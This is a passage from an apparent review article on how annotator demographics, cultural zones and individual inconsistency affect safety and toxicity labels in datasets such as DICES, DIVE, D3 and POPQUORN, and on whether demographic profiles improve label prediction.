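Six of the eight datasets show an effect of cultural zone beyond demographics, so a pool that matches a census on age, gender and ethnicity can still be skewed by country. In DICES-990, whose annotators come from the United States and India, Asian annotators were more likely than White ones to flag a conversation when the model included only demographics. Adding cultural zone, which here separates India from the United States, reversed the sign of the coefficient for Asian annotators and left it indistinguishable from zero. Annotators in India had about six times the odds of flagging a conversation as those in the United States. The ethnicity effect had mostly reflected country. The estimate is imprecise because there were only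 119 annotators, but a developer who recruited more Asian Americans to represent Indian users would probably have missed the difference.

In DIVE, however, zones added nothing once the model included ethnicity. Zones predicted the labels when assigned by country of birth but not when assigned by nationality.

The answer can also depend on how finely the analyst divides the countries. CREHate covers Australia, Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Africa. Zones sort these countries into two groups, whose annotators did not differ significantly. But this grouping averages out a difference that appears when the analyst divides the map into four quadrants along its axes. The quadrants sort the same annotators into three groups, and those in the secular, survival-oriented quadrant were significantly stricter than those in the secular, self-expression quadrant.

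### Significant effects and combinations of attributes

Many studies report that demographic groups label differently. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people recruited to match the United States population on sex, age and race. The annotators rated offensiveness, rated politeness, answered questions and rewrote text. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than other groups did, and people over 60 rated them as more offensive than middle-aged people did. Men and women did not differ significantly. Education, which earlier work had mostly ignored, also had an effect on some tasks.

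A significance test checks whether chance alone could plausibly have produced a difference. With more than a thousand annotators, even a small difference can be significant. POPQUORN is therefore good evidence that some groups differ on average, but it gives no reason to expect that a person's group will predict their labels well.

The effects also change from one dataset to another. Black annotators gave higher harm ratings than White annotators in DIVE and POPQUORN, but in CREHate, Black annotators had about 20 percent lower odds of flagging a post. Mohammadi and colleagues estimated that being Black multiplied the odds of calling a tweet sexist by 5.5, and that living in Africa multiplied them by 0.06. Together, these estimates imply that a Black annotator in Africa has about a third of the odds of a White annotator in Europe. Weights based on the category "Black" would therefore push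 the average in opposite directions depending on where the annotators live.

Some effects appear only when the analyst combines attributes. In D3, the gap between women's and men's average ratings is 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Saakyan and colleagues then let the effect of gender differ by cultural zone:

| Cultural zone | Women's average rating minus men's |
|---|---|
| English-speaking | +0.26 |
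| Protestant Europe | +0.19 |
| Latin America | +0.06 |
| African-Islamic | −0.05 |
| West and South Asia | −0.07 |
| Confucian | −0.28 |

Women are stricter than men in the English-speaking countries and more lenient in the Confucian ones, so the differences cancel in the pooled data. Age differences also reverse between zones, with annotators over 50 giving lower ratings than those under 30 in English-speaking countries and higher ratings in the African-Islamic zone. Weighting the whole pool by gender would hardly change the average rating, but weighting by gender within each zone could change it noticeably where the pool has too few women.

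D3 was the only dataset in which these combinations of demographics and zone significantly improved the model. It was also by far the largest, and the only one with age and gender balanced within each zone. The other seven may have no such effects, or too few annotators in each combination to detect them. So finding that demographics explain little of the variation in a mixed international pool is weak evidence that they don't matter within any one country.

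### Personal difference or inconsistency

Categories explain almost none of the variation in how annotators label the same item. Some of the rest comes from lasting differences between people, and the annotator term gives a minimum for that share. This term, which measures how strict each annotator is in general, accounts for 14 percent of the within-item variation in CREHate, 27 percent in DIVE, 28 percent in D3 and about half in DICES-990. Demographics and zones explain only a small part of these differences in strictness.

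The residual is harder to interpret because it mixes stable views about particular kinds of content with inconsistent ratings. An annotator who is lenient in general may have firm views about insults to religion and rate such a post high every time. Another might rate the post 40 today and 80 next week. Only the first case reflects a view that a developer could represent, but the two can't be distinguished when each person labels each item once.

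Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same person had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 19.9 percent of the similar pairs were inconsistent. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

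The figure for PluriHarms, a set of prompts rated for harm, was 35.7 percent. That overstates the problem, because the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in some of the pairs. On pairs they considered equivalent, 29 percent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

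Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted 44 repeated judgments from PRISM by likely cause. They attributed 57 percent to annotators having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 32 percent to annotators forming an opinion on the spot and weighing the considerations differently each time. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in all 44 cases, so these percentages describe inconsistent judgments, not annotation in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' reading of each case.

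These counts measure how often people contradict themselves, not how much of the variance their contradictions account for. To estimate that share, a developer would need to have annotators rate some items twice. Suppose D3's annotators had done this, and their first and second ratings correlated at 0.7 within items. Lasting differences between annotators would then make up 70 percent of the within-item variation, with 28 percent from general strictness and 42 percent from personal views about particular content. Inconsistency would make up the other 30 percent.

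Annotators' inconsistency makes categories look slightly weaker than they are, because no attribute can predict a person's random changes of mind. Even if half of the within-item variation in DIVE were inconsistency, demographics would explain 4.8 percent of the stable part, up from 2.4 percent of the total, and most lasting disagreement would still be between people whom the categories don't distinguish.

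Annotators' inconsistency doesn't necessarily cancel out when their ratings are averaged. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. The scale may explain part of this link, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. If the rest is real, it is a source of error that demographic weights can't correct. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

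### What a small share implies for each purpose

A category that explains little of the variation in ratings can still matter when estimating a population's average. Cultural zones explain 1.5 percent of the within-item variation in D3, yet annotators in the African-Islamic zone gave average ratings 0.49 points higher than those in the Confucian zone, a gap equal to three-quarters of the standard deviation of strictness among all annotators. If a developer recruited annotators only in English-speaking countries and half the users lived in African-Islamic countries, the average rating would be 0.15 points too low, provided that each zone's annotators judge like its population. Gender explains almost none of the variation, which suggests that weighting D3 as a whole by gender would achieve little.

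Share of variance is the wrong statistic for deciding whether a pool overlooks a particular group, because it averages over all items and gives small groups little influence. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also counted culturally sensitive items. They divided the annotators among the four quadrants of the cultural map and used the votes on each item to estimate the probability that a majority of people in each quadrant would call it unsafe. They classed an item as culturally sensitive if, more likely than not, exactly one quadrant would have such a majority. One example was a text attacking the Roman Catholic Church. All five annotators in the traditional, self-expression quadrant found it harmful, but none of the eight in the secular, self-expression quadrant did.

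Roughly 10 percent of the items met this definition, which is the source of the one-in-ten estimate of items wrongly labeled safe. The rate was between 10.9 and 13.9 percent in the four datasets with the most usable items and 3 percent in Severity. The estimate should be treated with caution because it depends heavily on the probability threshold. When the researchers required a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the average rate fell from 10.5 to 3.4 percent.

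Chance can also make an item count as culturally sensitive. If two large quadrants were both evenly split on an item, random variation in who voted would make it count as sensitive about 31 percent of the time at the lower threshold and 10 percent at the higher one. Shuffling annotators among the quadrants and recounting the sensitive items would show how much of the 10 percent is due to chance.

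Chance alone would not explain which quadrant objects, though. The traditional, survival-oriented quadrant was the lone objector on 289 of the 485 sensitive items in D3 and on 107 of 130 in DICES-990, where it consists of the Indian annotators.

The 107 items that an all-American pool would have missed are 11 percent of DICES-990, but nearly half of the 223 items that the Indian annotators would probably have called unsafe.

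Categories that explain only a small share of the variation within an item are of little use for predicting one person's rating. Knowing an annotator's age, gender and ethnicity would reduce the typical error in guessing their rating of a DIVE image by about 1 percent, compared with about 15 percent for knowing how strict they generally are. A model that allowed for combinations of attributes, or for groups that are strict about some topics and lenient about others, might make better predictions from the same categories.

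## Observational studies of agreement within and between groups

Another way to judge a category is to compare pairs of annotators. Within-group disagreement is how often two annotators from the same category label the same item differently, and between-group disagreement is how often two annotators from different categories do. If a category is related to the labels, pairs from different groups should disagree more often than pairs from the same group. The common objection to demographic categories, that people disagree more within groups than between them, can be true of one group but not of two groups on average.

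### Disagreement within and between two groups

Suppose that the labels are yes or no, and that a share p of one group and a share q of another would flag an item. Two people from the first group disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One person from each group disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two within-group figures from the between-group figure gives

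between-group disagreement − average within-group disagreement = (p − q)²

A square is never negative, so between-group disagreement is always at least as high as the within-group average.

| Flagging rates | Within the first group | Within the second group | Average within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

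The rates of 0.40 and 0.50 are from the young and old annotators in the earlier hypothetical pool. That 10-point gap raises disagreement by only 1 point, from 0.49 to 0.50. Anyone who looked only at disagreement would probably conclude that age was irrelevant, although the estimate from a pool that is 80 percent young is off by 3 points on this item.

Members of a group can disagree with one another more often than with outsiders, even when the two groups apply a label at very different rates. If the rates are 60% and 90%, two members of the first group disagree 48% of the time, compared with 42% for a pair drawn from both groups. This is because the first group is close to an even split, while nearly everyone in the second group sides with the first group's majority. The more divided group shows this pattern whenever both groups lean the same way.

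The largest gap that Wang and colleagues found between same-group and different-group pairs was 3.1 percentage points, in datasets where pairs agree 63 to 71 percent of the time. Even this small gap implies that the groups' flagging rates typically differ by about 18 points on an item, because the square root of 0.031 is about 0.18. For two groups of equal size, that difference would account for about 5 percent of the variation within an item, which is consistent with the shares of variance the researchers measured.

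The 18-point gap is approximate because the formula is exact for two groups that count equally, while real attributes often have several groups of different sizes. It is also the largest of many comparisons, so chance probably inflated it, and most attributes would give a smaller gap. Still, an 18-point gap in the same direction on every item would bias the average of an 80/20 pool by more than 5 points.

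A disagreement figure detects gaps that run in opposite directions on different items, which a comparison of the groups' overall averages could miss completely. Like a share of variance, it doesn't show the direction of a gap, because squaring removes the sign.

### The Group Association Index

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) combines the two kinds of comparison into one number, the Group Association Index, which is the agreement among a group's members divided by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A value of 1 means that the labels have little or no association with the group. Members agree more with one another than with outsiders when the value is above 1, and less when it is below 1. Prabhakaran and colleagues take a value below 1 as a sign of patterns that the category doesn't capture, such as subgroups with different views, but the group may also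 just be more evenly split than the rest, as the example with rates of 0.60 and 0.90 shows.

The researchers mostly measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance, that is, if all the annotators kept the labels they gave but scattered them at random over the items. To measure a group's agreement with outsiders, the researchers use a version of alpha that compares only pairs from different groups. To test an index for significance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and count how often the shuffled data give a more extreme value.

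The correction for chance makes the index a poor guide to annotator skew. Suppose one group flags half the items at a rate of 0.20 and the other half at 0.60, and a second group flags the same items at 0.40 and 0.80. The second group is 20 points stricter on every item, and an 80/20 pool would misjudge every item by 6 points. Yet alpha is 0.167 within each group and 0.154 between them, so the index is only 1.08. The correction removes most of a uniform difference in strictness, so the index mainly reflects whether members of a group agree about which items are worse than others.

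Because the index is a ratio, it can also be large when the agreement figures are small. In D3, the international dataset of offensive texts, annotators over 50 from the Chinese cultural sphere have an index of 2.2, the highest that Prabhakaran and colleagues report in their main results. These annotators' agreement is 0.137 with one another and 0.061 with everyone else, a difference of 0.08. A group with agreement of 0.50 and 0.42 would have the same difference but an index of 1.2.

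### Whether finer categories are a remedy

If a broad category mixes people who judge differently, dividing it further might produce groups whose members judge alike. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues built DIVE, the set of AI-generated images discussed earlier, partly to test this (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025). It has 637 annotators in the United States and the United Kingdom, about 21 for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups.

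Gen Z annotators, aged 18 to 27, have an index of 1.03 as a whole, which means they agree with one another only slightly more than with other people. Dividing them by ethnicity gives 1.38 for Black, 1.19 for White, 1.12 for Latinx, 1.06 for South Asian and 1.00 for East Asian annotators, so young Black annotators agree with one another considerably more than with other people.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found something similar in DICES-350, in which 104 American annotators judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. White annotators have an index of 0.91, which suggests that they don't form a group. But the index is 1.26 for White men and 0.75 for White women. The men agree with one another largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe".

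These examples make finer categories look better than they are. Of DIVE's 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, only two have an index that remains significant after correction for multiple tests: Gen Z Black annotators and Millennial Black annotators, at 1.29. Five of the 15 have an index below 1, and the lowest, 0.83, is shared by Latinx and East Asian annotators aged 44 and over. The average index is 1.04 for the five ethnic groups and 1.05 for the 15 combinations, so dividing the ethnic groups by age hardly raises it. The division mainly spreads the values further apart, which smaller samples would do even if age made no difference.

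Nor do the finer patterns carry over well from one dataset to the other:

| Group | Index in DICES-350 | Annotators in DICES-350 | Index in DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.26 | 9 | 1.02 |
| White women | 0.75 | 16 | 1.14 |
| Latinx women | 1.20 | 12 | 1.03 |
| Black women | 1.13 | 16 | 1.12 |

DIVE has around 64 annotators in each of these groups. Images and conversations may provoke different reactions, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But a developer who concluded from the conversations that White men are unusually cohesive and White women unusually divided would have been wrong about the images. Only the figure for Black women is similar for both. Prabhakaran and colleagues chose not to test more combinations because, with enough tests, some will look significant by chance.

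DIVE also shows that even a large, carefully balanced pool can provide too few labels to measure agreement within small groups. Each annotator judged about 50 of the 1,000 images, so each combination of gender, age and ethnicity supplied roughly one label per image. Measuring agreement within a combination takes at least two labels per image. Rastogi and colleagues recruited by combination but had little basis for an index at that level, so they report it only for single attributes and pairs of attributes. Even when grouped by age and ethnicity alone, a typical image has only two labels, or one pair, from each group. An ordinary pool of 100 annotators would have about three people in each of the 30 combinations, so weighting by combination would run into the problem of sparse cells.

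Finer categories are worth using where there is evidence for a particular combination of attributes. DIVE gives some reason to treat Black annotators under 44 as a separate stratum for image judgments, but little reason to cross every attribute with every other. Even within its most cohesive group, alpha is only 0.33, compared with 0.24 between that group and everyone else. Two young Black annotators still disagree often, so one's ratings can't replace the other's.

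The index may be the wrong tool for finding harms that a general pool overlooks. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small safety panels by drawing five labels from one group and five from everyone else. They counted the images that the group's panel would call unsafe and the other panel safe in at least half of 100 draws. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, Black, Latinx and South Asian annotators each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6 percent) that the rest of the pool would have passed. Latinx annotators did so even though their index is 0.99. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each image has only about six labels from any one ethnic group, so the 100 draws mostly reuse the same people and can't show whether other members of the group would have objected.

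### Content about the annotator's own group

Group differences may be larger when the content is about the annotator's own group. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, studied this with 6,822 posts, each about one of eight groups: women and Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people. Language models wrote the posts and the surrounding conversations. Three annotators from the group and three from outside it, all in the United States, judged each post. The two sets of annotators reached different verdicts on 27.5 percent of the posts.

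That figure can't be compared with the 3.1 points from Wang and colleagues, because panels of three often disagree by chance. If 20 percent of people would call a post toxic, whatever group they belonged to, two panels of three would reach different majority verdicts 19 percent of the time. At 30 percent, they would differ 34 percent of the time. Splitting each post's six annotators at random and recounting the disagreements would show how much of the 27.5 percent comes from group membership.

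The direction of the disagreements is better evidence. If they were due to chance, outsiders would be too strict about as often as too lenient. But in posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people, outsiders more often saw harm that insiders didn't see. In posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that insiders recognized. The two kinds of error were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Giving more weight to the people a post is about would therefore make a filter more lenient for several groups.

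The wording of the question probably matters too. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so outsiders had to guess how other people would react. DIVE's annotators rated both how harmful they personally found an image and how harmful others would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Black annotators' average rating was 0.43 points higher than White annotators' on the first question, but only 0.20 points higher on the second. The gap between women and men shrank from 0.23 to 0.09. A developer can thus reduce the differences between groups by changing the question, without changing the annotator pool. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the labels are meant to record annotators' own reactions or their guesses about other people's.

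Census weights don't account for whether an annotator belongs to the group that a post is about. If a developer weights a whole dataset by religion, Muslim annotators have the same small influence on posts about Muslims as on posts about anything else. To use the differences that Suvarna and colleagues found, the developer would have to divide annotators separately for each post, into those who belong to its target group and those who don't.

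The practical gain from doing so was modest in their experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 other posts, counting the insiders' verdict as correct.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders only | 72.3% |
| Majority of insiders and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Insiders only | 75.2% |

Labels from outsiders alone produced 8 of the 11 points of improvement, although the test favored insiders by design. The difference between using only insiders and using everybody was two of the 669 posts. Most of what the model learned was common to both groups, and including insiders in equal numbers supplied nearly all of the rest.

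### Whether the same effects appear in new annotators

A difference between groups is useful for correction only if it would also appear among other members of the same groups. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, tested this on D3. They randomly split its 4,309 annotators into two halves with similar characteristics. Both halves had labeled the same texts under the same instructions. They fitted a multilevel model to each half, using the annotators' demographics and moral attitudes, linguistic features of the texts, and combinations of these, such as whether women react differently to texts with a certain kind of slur. The model pulled small or uncertain effects strongly toward zero. They kept an effect only if zero fell outside its 90 percent credible interval, the range that contains the effect with 90 percent probability under the model.

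Roughly half of the retained effects appeared in both halves of the data. The only annotator characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves was a moral attitude, the importance people place on protecting others from harm. Annotators from Egypt reacted differently to abusive words in one half, but the effect did not pass the test in the other.

Maurer and colleagues take the missing half as a sign of variation within groups. It could also come from the strict cutoff, since a real effect can just pass it in one sample and just miss it in another. If every effect were real and had a two-in-three chance of being detected in each half of the data, half of all the effects found would appear in both. So the other effects may be real, but the result shows that a developer can't rely on a single sample to identify which effects are, even with more than 2,000 annotators.

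Their analysis also weakens some of the earlier evidence for demographic effects. Pei and Jurgens had found that age and race were associated with offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN. Maurer and colleagues added a term for each annotator's personal strictness, and no annotator characteristic then had an effect by itself. They suggest that this term may explain why the results differ. The offensiveness part of the dataset has only 262 annotators, so a few unusually strict people in one group can look like a group difference. But their method is deliberately cautious, and with so few annotators it could easily miss a moderate group difference.

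Age did matter in combination with the text, as the number of hateful words in a comment made more difference to older annotators' ratings than to younger ones'. In another dataset, on hate speech, the effect of age depended on politics. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Weighting by age alone would miss this pattern, and a census doesn't record political views.

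One apparent religious difference in the hate-speech dataset arose by chance. Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to texts with slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. More Hindu annotators than usual had happened to receive such texts, and they had tended to rate them as not hateful. Each text had only about four annotators, so a few chance assignments were enough to create the pattern.

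Accidents of this kind are a serious problem when a few annotators represent a whole group. Half of D3 averages about 100 annotators per country. If samples of that size produce different results about how Egyptians react to abusive words, three or five Egyptians are too few to establish this. If 60 percent of a group would call a post harmful, the majority of a three-member panel would reach the opposite verdict 35 percent of the time, and the majority of a five-member panel 32 percent of the time. With 101 members, the risk falls to about 2 percent. A developer who wants a small group's verdict on one post therefore needs dozens of its members. A few labels per post can be enough to estimate the group's average over thousands of posts, provided that many different members supply them.

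## Prediction experiments with demographic profiles and annotator identities

Researchers can also test a demographic category by trying to predict labels with it. They train a model on part of a dataset and use it to predict each annotator's labels on the rest. One version of the model gets only the text, and another also gets the annotator's demographic profile, for example "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree". A third gets the text and, instead of the profile, a number unique to that annotator. If the profile or the identifier is related to how people label, the predictions should improve.

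A regression finds only the patterns that the analyst has specified, while a neural network can learn others, such as older annotators reacting more strongly to one kind of insult. If adding a demographic profile doesn't improve the network's predictions, that is stronger evidence against the profile's usefulness than a small regression coefficient, provided that the network has enough data to learn from.

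The results depend heavily on whether researchers hold back texts or annotators for testing. If they hold back texts, the training data still includes other labels from every annotator in the test. Holding back annotators means the model has to predict the labels of people who are absent from the training data. This second test is closer to the problem of annotator skew, because a correction has to estimate how people outside the annotator pool would label.

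### The ecological fallacy

Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring something about an individual, such as how one annotator will label, from their group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) built an early prediction experiment around this fallacy in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. In their example, White annotators may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, but that doesn't mean every White annotator is.

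The researchers took 111,780 ratings that 5,002 Americans had given to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and converted them to "toxic" or "non-toxic". Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's own labels. In a second version, they added a layer shared by all annotators of the same gender, and they did the same for age, education and sexual orientation. Because extra layers can improve a model by making it larger, they also built a third version that kept the group layers but randomly shuffled the annotators among the groups.

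They scored the models by macro-average F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its guesses of that label that are right. The macro-average counts every label equally. A perfect score is 100.

| Annotators | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
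| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences between models is statistically significant, and for most groups the shuffled version had the highest average score.

Gender and age may still affect labels. The baseline had already learned from each annotator's own labels, which reflect any such effect. Knowing the annotator's group can then add little, even if women and men differ considerably on average. The researchers also tested only one attribute at a time, and they suggest that such groups may be too coarse.

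### Known annotators and strangers

Two years later, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) directly compared demographic profiles with annotator identifiers and tested both on annotators who were not in the training data. It combined five datasets from the United States, with 21,632 texts, 2,614 annotators and 147,297 labels in total.

| What annotators judged | Texts | Annotators | Strangers in the test |
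|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 53 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 53 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 102 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 25 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 297 |

For each task, the team trained Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the annotator's race, age, gender and education, the text with an identifier for the annotator, and the text with both. They repeated each training run 30 times.

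When the model had already seen other labels from the same annotators, profiles improved the scores slightly on all five tasks. Identifiers improved them much more, and a profile added nothing once the model had the identifier. The paper presents these scores in charts, without a table. A smaller trial with another model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern on two tasks.

An annotator identifier lets the model learn from a person's earlier labels. The model had about 30 to 35 labels per person in four of the tasks and 244 in the safety task. A person's general strictness is probably the easiest thing to learn from these labels. Demographics explained only a small part of the differences in strictness in the safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analyzed.

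The safety task may exaggerate the advantage of identifiers. The dataset has 104 annotators after low-quality ones are removed, but the paper's training and test sets contain 123. If some of the extra 19 marked everything safe without reading it, an identifier would have made their labels very easy to predict.

For annotators the model had not seen in training, neither demographic profiles nor identifiers improved predictions more than negligibly. This was expected for identifiers, because an unseen identifier carries no information. The result for profiles is more informative, because the same profiles had improved predictions for known annotators.

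To explain the difference, the team split the known annotators into those whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set and those with one of the most common combinations. In the politeness data, for example, 24 annotators were White women in their sixties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. Profiles helped mostly with the unique combinations and gave no consistent or substantial gain for the common ones. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individual annotators whose labels it had already seen.

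Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possibility, that people with rare profiles have had more unusual experiences, which affect their labels more. The test on strangers can't easily rule this out, because when only one annotator has a given profile, the model can't learn about that profile from anyone else.

Other experiments have had different results. In a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, which the paper cites, profiles improved the predictions of individual ratings, while identifiers made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

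The test on strangers is good evidence that age, gender, race and education do little to predict an unfamiliar person's label. It is much weaker evidence about averages, because moderate differences between groups hardly change the score. In the earlier example of young and old annotators, age didn't change the best guess for anyone, but the wrong mix of ages still biased the average.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Two tasks had 53 strangers and one had 25. The paper's confidence intervals measure variation among the 30 training runs, not how much the scores would change with a different set of strangers.

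### Individuals, groups and populations

Wang and colleagues predicted averages as well as individual labels. They used D3, DICES and POPQUORN, prompted nine language models without further training, and trained four smaller ones. For each post, a model wrote a short analysis, estimated what share of a broad population would find it offensive, and then gave a yes/no verdict for one annotator.

One version of each model got only the text of the post. A second also got the annotator's profile and had to state whether this person would be more offended than the population, less offended or about the same. A third also had to explain how the annotator's background might affect their reading of the post.

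The researchers first compared each of the model's verdicts with the annotator's actual label. They then averaged the verdicts over the annotators in each demographic group, and finally over everyone who had labeled the item, and compared these averages with the averages of the actual labels. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for random guessing, is the average of the shares of offensive and non-offensive labels that the model predicts correctly.

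| Models and measure | Text only | With profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, individuals: balanced accuracy | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Prompted, groups: squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Prompted, population: squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Trained, individuals: balanced accuracy | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Trained, groups: squared error | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
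| Trained, population: squared error | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Profiles made almost no difference to the prompted models' predictions for individuals and slightly hurt the trained models' predictions. For the population, they cut the prompted models' squared error by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. The estimated share of offended annotators was then typically wrong by about 36 percentage points, down from about 44. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to averaging, which removes individual quirks and leaves the differences between groups.

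These results don't contradict *Beyond Demographics*. In both papers, a profile hardly helps to predict an individual's label. The gain appears only in averages, which the earlier experiments didn't score in this way. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues said that they could draw no conclusion about combined predictions. Their later experiment has a hint of the same effect. On texts that divided the annotators, profiles brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real spread, though identifiers brought it closer still.

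However, part of the gain in averages may have little to do with demographics. A text-only model gets the same input for every annotator of a post, so it makes essentially the same prediction for all of them, and the average is close to 0 or 1. If 40 of 100 annotators found the post offensive and the model always predicts "no", the squared error of the average is 0.16. A model that predicts "yes" for 30 of them has an error of 0.01, even if it picked those 30 at random. Profiles make the predictions vary, and this alone could bring the average closer to the truth.

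Shuffling the profiles among the annotators, as in the 2023 experiment, would separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues report no such test, but their comparison models provide a substitute. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, estimates the probability that a label will be "offensive". The researchers averaged BERT's yes/no predictions in one analysis and used its probabilities in another.

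| Input to BERT | Squared error, averaged verdicts | Squared error, probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.120 | 0.029 |
| Text and written profile | 0.088 | 0.030 |
| Text and learned profile vector | 0.111 | 0.028 |

Profiles reduced the error of BERT's averaged yes/no verdicts but made practically no difference to its probabilities, which were far more accurate than the verdicts with or without a profile. So for BERT, profiles mainly made up for information that converting the probabilities to verdicts had removed.

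The larger language models benefited somewhat from profiles even when they didn't give yes/no verdicts. When the prompted models estimated the offended share of the population directly, their squared error was 0.065 from the text alone, half that of the best averaged verdicts, and 0.050 with profiles and reasoning. But the 0.050 came from averaging a model's estimates for all the annotators of an item, and averaging many slightly different guesses usually reduces error, whatever makes them differ. Before this averaging, the errors were 0.067 from the text alone and 0.059 with profiles and reasoning, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

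Profiles may also help by leading the models to account for disagreement among people. From the text alone, the models estimated that 37 percent of the items would each offend fewer than 10 percent of people. With profiles and reasoning, that share fell to 26 percent, closer to the true figure of 17 percent. The improvement was largest on the items that divided annotators most evenly.

Some evidence suggests that the models also used real knowledge about groups. When they had to explain the effect of an annotator's background, their estimates followed the groups' actual tendencies more closely than the text-only models' estimates did. Prompted models could detect when a group reacted unusually to a particular item, but they beat chance by less than 4 percentage points. One trained model correctly predicted that a Canadian annotator would object to a post about Canadians. The written explanations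 could also repeat stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offense.

Wang and colleagues compared their predictions with the average labels of the same annotators whose profiles the models had received, so better predictions don't show that profiles can correct a skewed pool. To test that, they would have had to remove most of a group from the pool and then try to recover the full pool's average.

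The closest test was a model trained on D3 without annotators from Oceania or Brazil, those over 50, those who gave their gender as "other", and those at one socioeconomic level. The model predicted individuals in the missing groups about as well as the others, with a balanced accuracy of 0.556 for the missing groups and 0.546 for the rest. But the squared error of its population averages was 0.122 for the missing groups and 0.070 for the groups it had seen. A correction would have to rely on these averages when a pool lacks a group altogether. Even a squared error of 0.070 means the average is typically off by 26 points on a single item. That is much larger than the few points of bias that a lopsided pool might cause, though such errors may partly cancel over many items.

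### Richer profiles

Four attributes may describe people too crudely. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reused the toxicity ratings from the 2023 experiment and added a hate speech dataset. Its profiles covered education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality, and details such as income, parenthood or the importance of religion.

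Their method turns each profile into a vector, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. Training moves two annotators' vectors closer together when they give a text the same label and further apart when they disagree. The F1 scores in this experiment, which have a maximum of 1, cover only the "hateful" or "toxic" label.

| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.415 | 0.486 |
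| Separate output for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and a plain list of attributes | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Text and learned profile vectors | 0.725 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that richer combinations of attributes do help explain how people label. They attribute the 2023 null result to the model's design, because an output layer for a single annotator can't learn much from about 20 labels. The criticism is reasonable, and in their own test the model with a separate output for each annotator did worse than the models with profiles.

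The size of the gain is doubtful, though. The text-only model was trained on majority verdicts and the models with profiles on individual labels, so the profile isn't the only difference between them. The result also depends on the software that converts the text into numbers. With RoBERTa, the language model from the 2023 experiment, text alone scored 0.702 on hate speech and the best profile model scored 0.710, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The gain on toxicity was clearer, from 0.613 to 0.645.

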